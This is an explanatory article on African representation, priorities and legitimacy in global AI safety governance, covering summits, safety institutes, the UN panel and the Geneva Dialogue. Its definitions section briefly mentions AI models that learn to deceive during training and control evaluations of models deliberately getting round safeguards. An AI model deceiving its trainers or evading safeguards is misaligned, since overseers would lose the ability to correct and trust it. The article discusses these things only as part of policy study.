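# Africa in the global AI alignment debate: representation, needs and the right to build AI

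## The complaint and the terms it uses

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or wider effects on society. Since 2023 governments have held international summits on the subject, and several have set up public bodies to test the most advanced models. The companies that build those models publish policies on the dangers they look for. Most of these companies and public bodies are in North America, Europe and Asia. Many African researchers, and some African officials, say that the debate leaves their countries out, concentrates on dangers that are not their most pressing, and could lead to rules that keep them from building their own AI.

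Liz Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) illustrates the complaint with ordinary systems. A credit-scoring program shuts informal workers out of finance. Citizens have no real way to refuse a digital identity scheme. An automated welfare system offers no appeal, and a medical translation model fails in a language nobody tested it in. She also cites a United Nations scientific panel that found cases of machine translation rendering antibiotics as insecticides.

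Orembo sorts such cases using a distinction between model risks and deployment risks, which much of the African writing shares. Model risks come from what a model can do or tends to do, such as deceiving its users or helping someone make a weapon. Deployment risks arise when a system is used in particular institutions, in particular languages and with particular people. A model can pass every test for the dangers of advanced AI and still do harm once a bank or a ministry uses it, because those tests don't cover harms that come from the setting. Orembo calls the worry about model risks legitimate, but she objects that safety bodies measure those risks and leave deployment risks largely unmeasured.

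### Three claims

The complaint contains three claims: that Africans have too little say in the debate, that the risks being studied are not the ones that matter most to them, and that the remedies may restrict their own AI development. People who make one of these claims often make the others, but each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

Whether Africans have too little say depends on who takes part in decisions and whether their presence changes anything. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Orembo reports that a delegate from Pakistan complained at the meeting that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and that a South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Kofi Yeboah of the Mozilla Foundation made a similar point about Africa in Capital FM's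 *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?*, saying that the shortage of data centres gets the headlines but "a gap in who decides is harder to close".

The claim about risks is partly about facts (which harms occur, how often, and to whom) and partly about priorities. Someone can accept that a future model might help a terrorist make a pathogen and still think that wrongful exclusion from credit deserves more of the money and attention now. Someone else can accept all of Orembo's cases and reply that a pandemic would kill more people in Lagos than credit scoring would.

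The worry about remedies is that they would raise costs and restrict access. A rule that requires expensive testing would burden a start-up in Kigali far more than a company with billions in revenue. Limits on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt, would most affect developers who cannot afford to train a large model from scratch. Countries that have little AI industry today would then remain customers. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, described that outcome at a roundtable in February 2026, although he was criticising dependency in general rather than safety rules. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) reports that the results he said Africa should not want included systems that create dependency instead of capacity, and systems that extract African data while the value goes elsewhere.

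Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, dispute the premise that a country must choose between safety and opportunity. They argue that politics and institutions shape the trade-off, and that large technology firms influence which issues governments prioritise. They also conclude from speeches, press releases and national strategies that African governments pay close attention to AI's opportunities and comparatively little to its safety. If they are right, this complicates the claim about voice, because a larger role for those governments might lead to more discussion of growth without more discussion of harm.

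Africans also differ in which AI risks they fear. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* describes how Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI, a health technology company founded in Ghana, prompted an AI agent without safety guardrails to design toxic substances. He concluded that people are not taking the danger seriously enough. An African delegation could win a full seat at every summit and use it to press for more work on the risk of biological weapons. A restriction on open-weight models could address a real danger and still take away African developers' cheapest way to start building AI.

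### The terms

How much of the complaint succeeds depends on how broadly "AI safety" is defined. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025) describes it as research, strategies and policies meant to keep AI systems reliable, in line with human values and free of serious harm. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) includes social, economic and environmental harm, and separates safety from AI security, which protects models, data and infrastructure against malicious interference. Under this broad definition, a welfare system that allows no appeal is a safety problem, and a safety body that ignores it has neglected part of its own field. Under a narrow definition that covers only dangerous abilities of advanced models, the same system belongs to consumer protection or administrative law, and the complaint is then about how governments divide their attention between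 fields.

The wide definition also has critics. At a June 2025 seminar, summarised in EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), Samuel Segun distinguished safety (whether a system behaves reliably and avoids unintended harm) from ethics (whether the system and the society around it are just). Jantina de Vries warned that if safety absorbs the ethical questions, people may come to treat political problems as technical ones and assume that preventing harm is the same as achieving justice.

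Alignment, one part of AI safety, means making a system's goals and behaviour reliably match what people intend and value. It can fail because developers specified the wrong goal, or because a capable system learns to satisfy its training by deception. The definition does not specify whose values count, so where people disagree, someone has to decide.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 no longer counts as one. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for highly capable models that could have the ability to threaten public safety.

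A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it, and its purpose is to inform decisions on release and use. Ireri and colleagues describe three common kinds:

- Capability evaluations measure abilities, for instance whether a model can persuade or deceive.
- Propensity evaluations, also called alignment evaluations, examine what a model does by default when it has a choice of actions.
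- Control evaluations check whether safeguards still work when the model deliberately tries to get round them.

All three can be done without real users. Contextual evaluations, by contrast, examine how a model affects people's behaviour and decisions, and most of Orembo's cases would appear only in these evaluations.

Even the threshold for severe harm can depend on assumptions about where the harm occurs. Ireri and colleagues report that OpenAI's safety policy defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most African economies produce less than that in a year, so an AI failure could ruin one of them without reaching the financial threshold. Ireri and colleagues keep the threshold for deaths and injuries but replace the financial one with a loss of 5% of a country's gross domestic product, which is $5 billion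 for a country that produces $100 billion a year.

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Singapore are among the countries that have one, and some governments have renamed theirs security institutes. The institutes often rely on voluntary arrangements with companies for access to models before release. When Segun and colleagues wrote in August 2025, no African country had such an institute, though Kenya took part in the international network of institutes.

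### How developers build a language model

Most current arguments about AI safety concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers start with a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and train it on a huge amount of text from web pages, books and computer code. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each round to reduce the error. The resulting model can continue almost any passage in a language that is common in its training text, but it does not reliably give helpful answers or refuse dangerous requests. To improve this, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People write sample answers and choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the language model so that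 its answers score well with the second model. Developers can also replace some of the human ratings by writing a list of principles and having a model judge answers against it. Finally, the company, and sometimes an outside body, tests the model. A bad result may lead to more training, filters around the model, or a delayed release. Languages with little digital text are at a disadvantage from the start, the people who rate answers and write principles bring their own values to the work, and the testers choose which languages and dangers to examine.

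### Why the continent speaks partly through the African Union

The African Union (AU) is the continent's intergovernmental organisation, based in Addis Ababa. It replaced the Organisation of African Unity in 2002. It has fifty-five members, one more than the usual count of fifty-four African countries, because it admits the Sahrawi Arab Democratic Republic, which claims Western Sahara and has no seat at the United Nations. Heads of state and government meet in its Assembly, ambassadors meet in its Permanent Representatives' Committee, and a Commission does the daily work.

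Segun and colleagues argue for working through the AU on AI because African countries share a history of outside powers overriding their sovereignty, and because one coordinated position carries more weight abroad than dozens of separate ones. Orembo adds that few African states could staff an institute able to test advanced models, but a regional institute could pool the available specialists. The Standard's *AI Regulation Is Moving Fast*, an opinion piece from the Gambia, proposes that the AU align strategy, standards and representation abroad. Regional blocs such as the Economic Community of West African States would help regulators learn from one another, and national governments would handle implementation.

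The AU adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, when, according to Capital FM, only six African countries had a standalone national strategy. The AU strategy calls for technical safety standards and an annual conference on AI safety and security. But the AU cannot simply legislate for its members, and Segun and colleagues say the strategy's success depends on whether member states are willing and able to turn it into enforceable rules. The AU has also called for countries to cover AI-driven threats in their plans on women, peace and security (Whitehead, 2026, *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women*). An AU position is evidence of what governments could agree on, which may differ a good deal from what people in Senegal or Zambia want.

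### From data colonialism to African safety research

The complaint predates the current safety institutes. In the 2010s, critics of data colonialism argued that technology companies were taking data from poorer countries much as empires had taken land and minerals, and were selling back products that local people had no part in designing. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane applied the comparison to AI in Africa. In *Algorithmic Colonization*, a talk at a machine learning workshop, Birhane (2019) said that Western-made AI was spreading across the continent with great enthusiasm and little regulation, in a way that resembled earlier conquests. Birhane (2020) developed the argument at length in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*. She also wrote that corporate agendas drive the new colonialism, whereas governments drove the old one.

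She was criticising imported AI products. After the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, African critics also began to criticise the field that was supposed to make such products safe. In February 2025 Okolo introduced a series of commentaries at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, on how what she calls the Global Majority (broadly Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania) understands AI safety. She argued that the dominant discussion favours abstract future scenarios over harms that already fall on marginalised people. In May that year Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* urged the planned Africa AI Council to build "sovereign" safety capacity, meaning researchers, local evidence and testing methods under African control.

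Segun and twenty-four co-authors followed in August 2025 with a survey of the risks AI poses in Africa and a plan that included an African AI Safety Institute. One of them, Scott Timcke, summarized the argument at a webinar the next month: "AI safety without justice is just safety for some." These writers kept the field's vocabulary and asked to take part in its work, a more conciliatory position than Birhane's. In February 2026 Ireri and colleagues published more technical work on methods for finding severe risks that tests designed outside Africa might miss.

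Most of these authors are researchers, and several work at universities or institutes outside Africa. Segun and colleagues themselves observe that diaspora experts, academics and civil society groups do much of the continent's safety work. The wider African discussion of AI is more divided than the safety papers alone suggest. *The stories shaping Africa's AI future*, which Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Timcke published in Africa Is Country in July 2026, describes both the hope of leapfrogging and the fear of a new economy of extraction. Leapfrogging means that AI lets countries skip older stages of development, as mobile phones let them skip landlines.

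By late 2026 part of the complaint had entered international diplomacy. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a global framework for AI risks. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he also wanted to strengthen countries' capacity to test AI safety in their local contexts, without assuming that one model suits everybody. A week later, in *Who will decide whether AI is safe for Africa?* (B&FT, Ghana, 2026), the columnist Paulette Watson urged African governments and businesses to acquire the institutions, skills and technical means to evaluate for themselves the systems their economies increasingly depend on.

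## What "adequate weight" could mean

Anyone who says that Africa gets too little weight in AI safety needs some idea of how much would be enough. At least four principles could set that standard: everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it; attention should follow expected harm; people with local knowledge should take part because they improve the work; or rules bind only those who have consented to them. People often mix these principles. *The Right to AI* (2025), for instance, bases community participation on democratic legitimacy, social justice and two other grounds. But the four principles can lead to different conclusions about the same summit or research budget.

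### A say for everyone affected

A Roman legal maxim held that what touches everyone needs everyone's approval. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) gives the modern version, that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin takes this furthest in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), which argued, by Fung and Gray's summary, that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. The political scientist Robert Dahl had earlier reported a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that his people should vote in United States elections because of their effects on his country.

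Goodin returned to the question in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). He argues that voting by territory made sense when people dealt most often and most deeply with their neighbours. Now that governments and firms reach across borders, he thinks votes should be allocated according to who deals with whom. When an AI company in San Francisco changes which medical questions its chatbot will answer, the change affects a nurse in Kumasi the same afternoon, and on Goodin's principle she has a claim to influence the decision.

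Anna Stilz, in the same collection, denies that being affected is enough to create such a claim. She borrows a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick in which four men propose to a woman. Her answer will shape all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Stilz holds that groups have choices of this kind too. If the Navajo Nation considers teaching in Navajo or only in English, its decision affects textbook sellers and English teachers outside the Nation, but she thinks it belongs to the Navajo alone. Determining who should vote therefore requires first settling who has the right to decide what.

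The principle would also give outsiders a claim over African AI. If a Kenyan laboratory released an open-weight model that criminals in Ohio could misuse, Americans could claim influence over that release on the same grounds that Kenyans claim influence over American ones. People who want African control of African AI therefore also need a principle of self-determination. *Defining the demos* suggests limiting what any group may do to others instead of giving every affected person a vote. The nurse in Kumasi would then have a right to protection from the company's mistakes but no say in its policy.

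### Attention in proportion to expected harm

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A funder who used this as the standard would estimate the harms, wherever they occur, and divide money and researchers accordingly. The result would depend on what the funder counts.

Every number in this example is invented except the population figures. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses AI to create and release a new disease. The disease would disrupt everybody's life and kill 100 million people, spread evenly over the world. Suppose also that clinics in a West African region of 100 million people rely on a medical translation system. Each year the system gives 2 million patients a wrong instruction, and one in 2,000 of these errors is fatal, so 1,000 people die.

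The catastrophe's expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, ten times that of the translation system. Africa has 1.585 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people, according to the United Nations estimates for 2026 in *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED. About 1,900 of the 10,000 expected deaths would therefore be African, so an official who counted only African lives would still put the catastrophe first. A health minister who counted only lives in the region would put the translation system first, because the region's share of the catastrophe's expected deaths is about 120.

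The order changes again if the problems are ranked by expected deaths averted per research hour. Suppose a million extra hours would cut the probability of the catastrophe by a tenth, averting 1,000 expected deaths a year, and 20,000 extra hours would halve the fatal translation errors, averting 500.

| Measure (invented example) | Worldwide catastrophe | Translation failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year, world | 10,000 | 1,000 |
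| Expected deaths a year, Africa | about 1,900 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, the region | about 120 | 1,000 |
| Expected share of the region's people affected in a year | 0.01% | 2% |
| Yearly deaths averted per 1,000 extra research hours | 1 | 25 |

The last row doesn't mean that all the hours should go to translation, because errors get harder to fix as the easy ones disappear. If each further 20,000 hours halved the remaining deaths, translation would be the better use of time for the first 100,000 hours. After that, work on the catastrophe would be better, provided its yield held steady. A field would therefore be making a mistake if it spent either none or all of its time on translation.

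The probability of the catastrophe is the weak point in this comparison. If it were above 1 in 400 a year instead of 1 in 10,000, and the same work still cut it by a tenth, research on the catastrophe would rank higher from the first hour. Nobody can estimate this probability from past records, because the event has never happened. Whoever supplies the estimate therefore largely decides the ranking, which returns to the question of who takes part in the debate.

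Counting a single kind of harm can also mislead. Fung and Gray recount an example from Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich, who study philanthropy. The Gates Foundation gave some $100 million for HIV and AIDS treatment and care in Botswana, and deaths from AIDS fell significantly. Over the same period, infant mortality rose and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics think the better-paid AIDS work drew doctors and other health workers away from primary care. That causal claim is open to dispute, but a funder who tracked only AIDS deaths would have had no reason to investigate it.

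### Local knowledge

Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made a practical case for inclusion at Brookings' 2025 webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*. Evaluators want to know whether advanced models will help cybercriminals. Some of the largest scam operations are in Myanmar and Cambodia, so he argued that evaluators need people who know the region's languages and how its criminals work. Otherwise they may misjudge which tools the criminals would adopt. The same argument applies to fraud in Nigeria or clinics in Malawi.

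The philosopher Miranda Fricker adds a moral side to this. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) defines testimonial injustice as a hearer giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice. Fricker's example comes from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, in which Marge correctly suspects Ripley of murder and the victim's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. He misses the truth and wrongs Marge as a person capable of knowing things. MIT's *Epistemic Injustice* (2014), a set of lecture notes on Fricker's work, describes a related wrong called hermeneutical injustice, in which a community lacks the concepts to make sense of what a marginalised group experiences. A safety team may have such a gap if it has categories for deception and weapons but none for a patient poisoned because of a translation error.

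Usefulness is an unreliable basis for representation, though. Local knowledge may add nothing to some technical work, such as proving a theorem about neural networks, and then the argument gives no reason to include Africans in that work. Where it does add something, a company could hire a consultant for a week and use her knowledge without giving her any influence. Nationality is also a rough guide to local knowledge, since an engineer from Cairo may know no more about a rural clinic in Malawi than one from Leeds.

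The wrong to the speaker depends on prejudice, not on usefulness. A reviewer who rejects a weak paper from Accra does its author no injustice. The absence of African researchers also doesn't prove that anyone excluded them. Fricker describes a group whose members tend not to vote, for complicated social reasons, although no particular person or body excludes them. She still counts this as an exercise of power, one built into the social structure. Low African participation in AI safety could be structural in the same way, in which case money, training and visas would help more than changing how reviewers behave.

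### Consent to the rules

Consent matters most when safety work produces rules that others must follow. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. They call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses the sociological meaning, treating legitimacy as recognition by an audience. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that people can accept a process as fair and well considered while disagreeing with the decision.

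Companies set rules too. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) discusses the document in which Anthropic, an American AI company, describes what its Claude models should value. Publishing the document makes the company's choices transparent, but no democratic body authorised them. If that is a fault, it affects everyone, including Americans, and not only Africans.

It is hard to decide whose consent should make international rules legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane point out that many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, so their consent can't confer legitimacy. Requiring every state's agreement would let tyrannies veto valuable institutions. Weak states may also sign because they have little choice. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Trade Organization, which a small democracy can hardly stay out of. An African government that accepted a safety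 agreement to keep its access to advanced chips would be in much the same position.

They conclude that a global institution is presumptively illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, but that such consent isn't enough. Democratic states tend to be richer, and an institution answerable only to them could neglect the world's poorest people. Lefkowitz (2016) is more permissive, arguing in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement. On that view, a rule that prevented a pandemic could have some authority in Chad even though Chad had no part in writing it. The consent standard doesn't handle this case well unless it allows exceptions for emergencies, and powerful states would probably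 declare those emergencies.

### A voice and an outcome

Having a say is different from being protected. Stilz observes that a benevolent monarch might consider his subjects' interests and even let them plead their case, but they would still have no power. Similarly, a London team with no African members could train a model to refuse help with pathogens, which would protect people in Lagos as well as in London.

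A full delegation can also fail to change the outcome. Stilz imagines factories in Peru whose smoke drifts into Bolivia. If both peoples voted together, 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians and keep the factories running. A commission that heard the Bolivians and let them appeal, without giving them a vote, might protect them better. Attendance figures for AI summits therefore can't show whether Africans achieved their aims there.

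However, people still have a claim to a voice when the results are good. Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that the Gates Foundation should have given the people it helped some influence even if its grants had done only good, because it is disrespectful to decide for other adults what is good for them. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) likewise holds that a democratic theory of global AI governance has to cover both access to decisions and their outcomes. The African complaint is strongest where people have neither influence nor good outcomes, as when a translation system harms a clinic's patients who had no say in it.

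### Why population share settles little

Africa's share of the world's population seems like a neutral benchmark for adequate weight. That share has risen from about 18% a few years ago to 19% now, according to Pew Research Center's *5 facts about Africa's population growth*. If Africans make up 2% of a committee, the gap is at least a reason to ask why.

But Africa's share depends on who is counted and when. The same Pew analysis puts Africa's share of people under 25 at 28%. The birth rates in INED's table imply that about 36% of this year's babies are African. ONE Data projects that the continent will have nearly 38% of the world's population by 2100, and decisions about advanced AI may matter most to people alive then. Counting states instead of people also gives 28%, since Africa has 54 of the 193 members of the United Nations.

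Only one of the four standards could yield a population share directly, and only in a special case. If a decision affected everyone on Earth equally and everyone had an equal vote, Africans would cast 19% of the votes, or a smaller share if children were excluded, and could still lose every time. Expected harm depends on exposure and vulnerability rather than population. The knowledge a test needs may come from one clinician who speaks the right language, and a committee that is 19% African may not include such a person. Consent isn't a percentage. Any population share also treats Africans as a bloc, although they disagree about values as other people do.

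### Evidence for each standard

To apply the all-affected principle, one would need to identify the people whose important interests a particular decision affects. The decision might be a model's release or the text of a standard. One would then look for those people's influence on it, for instance by comparing drafts of a standard from before and after African delegates spoke.

Estimating expected harm requires incident records that show both how often people used a system and how often it failed. For events without precedent, it requires probability estimates with ranges that reflect the uncertainty. Funders would also need to know how much an extra hour of work achieves, which is probably the hardest figure to get.

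The case for local knowledge is the easiest to test. One team with local experts and one without could examine the same system, and a third party could check which team found more failures that matter. To test for Fricker's kind of injustice, researchers could send evaluators identical incident reports under different names and affiliations, some of them African, and compare how seriously the evaluators took each one.

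A government's signature is weak evidence of consent. It counts for more if the government could have refused without serious consequences and is accountable to its own public. For rules already in force, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* suggests asking the people who live under them whether they know whom to petition when the rules should change.

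## Who takes part and who has influence

In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General examined which countries had joined seven prominent efforts outside the UN to govern AI, including declarations from the first two AI safety summits. Every G7 member had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, had joined none.

The same body proposed a scientific panel and a dialogue open to every government. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so every African state now has at least one forum on AI that it can attend. How much influence a state gains by attending depends on whether its delegates can help set the agenda and write the text or can only speak. It also depends on money and, in safety work, on access to models that companies have not yet released.

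### The summits and the safety report

At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union issued a leaders' declaration. None of the ten was African, though Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda joined a broader ministerial statement. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty governments and organisations signed a statement that had wider African support than the earlier texts. Signatories included Senegal, South Africa and the African Union Commission, but the United Kingdom and the United States, which has the most frontier developers, refused to sign.

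The host has a good deal of control over what an AI summit discusses, as the summits' titles suggest. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit, and India an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next one in 2027. No African country has hosted a summit in this series, but Rwanda hosted a separate Global AI Summit on Africa in April 2025. Participants there endorsed the Africa AI Council, an initiative of Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries. Brookings expected the council to focus on building an AI industry and to avoid heavy regulation. The council is only one example, but this expectation fits Iluobe and Selvan's finding that African governments pay more attention to AI's opportunities than to its safety.

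The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI and its risks, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its advisory panel consists of one nominee from each of the 30 nations invited to Bletchley, plus the UN and the European Union, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Britain's 2023 guest list therefore determined which African governments could nominate an adviser. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had advisers on the 2025 edition. The advisers could comment on the content and were expected to promote the findings at home, but Bengio and a separate team of researchers wrote the text.

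### One African member among the safety institutes

The United States founded the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Kenya joined at the launch in San Francisco, represented by its technology envoy, Philip Thigo. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* called Kenya the only African nation in the network. Six months later, Brookings wrote of "Africa's exclusion" from the network's discussions, which was wrong if it meant that no African state was a member.

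In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain would coordinate it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is still the only African member.

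The network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice. The guidance tells outside evaluators how to choose benchmarks, how to get a model to perform at its best in a test, and what records to keep. It builds on existing publications, most notably one from the American standards agency. Three members also wrote papers on open questions:

- Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions, rather than just the model inside it.
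- Canada's discussed how much evaluators should disclose about their methods.
- France's discussed what to test first when time, computing power and expertise are short.

Singapore's question is close to the one African critics keep raising, and France's would matter to any future Kenyan testing team. Kenya wrote none of the three papers, probably because such work requires professional model testers. Orembo says that Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems, though she acknowledges that it has a regulatory sandbox, in which the Communications Authority supervises new AI applications.

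Membership doesn't guarantee access to unreleased models either. Companies share these models voluntarily, so a company that shows one to the British government has no duty to show it to the Kenyan government.

### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve from February 2026 to February 2029. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General chose the members for their expertise and for regional and gender balance, with no more than two of any nationality. Eight come from African countries: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. That is 20% of the seats, slightly more than Africa's share of the world's population.

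The figure changes if one counts members by where they work. In *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Kherroubi Garcia (2026) found that only three members were based in Africa, while nine were in the United States and more than half were in Europe and North America. The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that some African members work outside the continent. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal teaches at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zürich, and Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University. Vukosi Marivate works in Pretoria, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende works in Kampala, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian, runs a laboratory in Kenya for Microsoft.

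How much it matters where the panel's African members live depends on why one wants Africans on the panel. Kherroubi Garcia points out that people who move abroad don't stop being Senegalese or Nigerian, and they bring the experience of two places. Panel member Tegawendé Bissyandé is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. In a statement published by AI4D (2026), a network of African laboratories, he promised to push for assessments that cover developing countries' experience of AI safety, security and language. He seems a good source of local knowledge, but no member can consent to anything on a country's behalf, wherever they live, because they all serve in a personal capacity.

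The panel can't make rules. The UN has no power to review or approve its findings, which protects its independence. Its annual report synthesises existing research, so the panel has to rely on work that others have done. Orembo reports that Costa Rica's science minister said in Geneva that concentrated AI infrastructure leads to concentrated evidence about AI's risks. An African member can ask why nobody has tested a medical chatbot in Wolof, but the report can't include results until someone runs the test.

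The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military AI, which for some Africans leaves out the most urgent part. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) describes autonomous weapons as perhaps the most compelling case for global governance, citing a 2020 drone attack in Libya and the drones now used in Sudan's war. It adds that African policymakers worry about such weapons but mostly discuss them in private, so public statements may understate how much these governments care about at least this kind of dangerous AI.

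The General Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". American opposition still matters because the panel studies an industry whose leading companies are mostly American.

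### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the official summary records more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries, while one of the co-chairs said the day after the event ended that it had 2,200 participants from over 100 countries.

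None of these figures gives a separate number for Africa, but the official one implies a minimum. The UN has 193 members, so if all 163 delegations came from member states, 30 states were absent. Even if all 30 were African, 24 of Africa's 54 states would have attended. The real number was almost certainly higher.

African participants had some say over the agenda. Mwebantu's *Global AI governance* (2026) reports that Senegal's digital minister, Samba Diouf, co-chaired the session on AI divides, where he argued that developing countries should help to design and adapt AI tools as well as use them. The official summary also refers to moving beyond access towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI. This is only weak evidence of African influence on the text, because delegations from other regions were asking for the same thing. By contrast, Orembo writes that the organisers of the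 safety session framed it around making national rules compatible, which left little room for the South African and Pakistani objection that a few countries had already decided what safety meant.

Before the meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions from all regions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Because the submissions came from all regions, they can't show what African governments in particular think. But they suggest that giving governments more say in a forum would lead to more discussion of computing power and skills, and perhaps less of dangerous models.

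The Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* describes a meeting of campaigners, academics and companies on the day after the Dialogue. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, acknowledged the absence of groups such as indigenous peoples and the criticism that not every state could be accommodated. They had tried to pay for delegates who could not afford the journey. Several civil society organisations said they had had no chance to engage, and one description of the consultations was "more monologue than dialogue". Participants also complained that the panel's report put AI's opportunities first and lacked detail on harms in particular settings. The panel drew this complaint despite having eight African members, which is a reason not to judge representation by numbers alone. However, the same report found that AI's risks fall disproportionately on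 the Global South, which is much of what African critics have been arguing.

The Dialogue has no power to regulate. Its secretariat comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, the UN's technology office and the Secretary-General's office, according to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026). The next session is in New York in May 2027, and Orembo expects the secretariat to rely until then on background work by governments and other groups. If she is right, a well-prepared African paper in early 2027 could have more influence than a speech at the May session.

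The African Union has begun to prepare for international negotiations on digital technology and AI. On 7 September 2026, its Commission brought African ambassadors together in Geneva to coordinate a position, and on the same day it signed a cooperation agreement with the ITU that covers AI and technical standards. The meeting came two months too late to affect the first Dialogue. It may help with the second, but the Union's fifty-five members have to agree on a common position despite their differences, and some have national AI strategies and ambitions of their own.

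### When an African government leads

South Africa held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2025, which gave it more control over an agenda than any African government has had at an AI summit. The G20 digital ministers' meeting in Cape Town that September was meant to end in a joint declaration, but the United States rejected the draft. Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025) reports that the meeting instead produced a chair's declaration, which did not commit the G20 and left out formal language on rights-centred AI governance and data justice.

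Kenya had a partial success three months later. It led the UN Environment Assembly to adopt the first global resolution on AI and the environment, according to *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* in the Nairobi newspaper The Standard. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates objected to the passages on environmental effects over a system's whole life, and references to water and energy consumption were removed.

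Kenya is also the African state with the most visible place in AI diplomacy, and its record shows why a government's participation does not fully represent its citizens. Tombe and Kilungu describe how networks of accounts spread pro-government messages during the 2024 protests against a tax bill, using AI-generated pictures, some of which showed demonstrators waving Russian flags. Protesters also used AI, including a chatbot that explained the bill clause by clause. A young Kenyan who used that chatbot might not feel that her government represents her on the misuse of AI.

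### Decisions among a few

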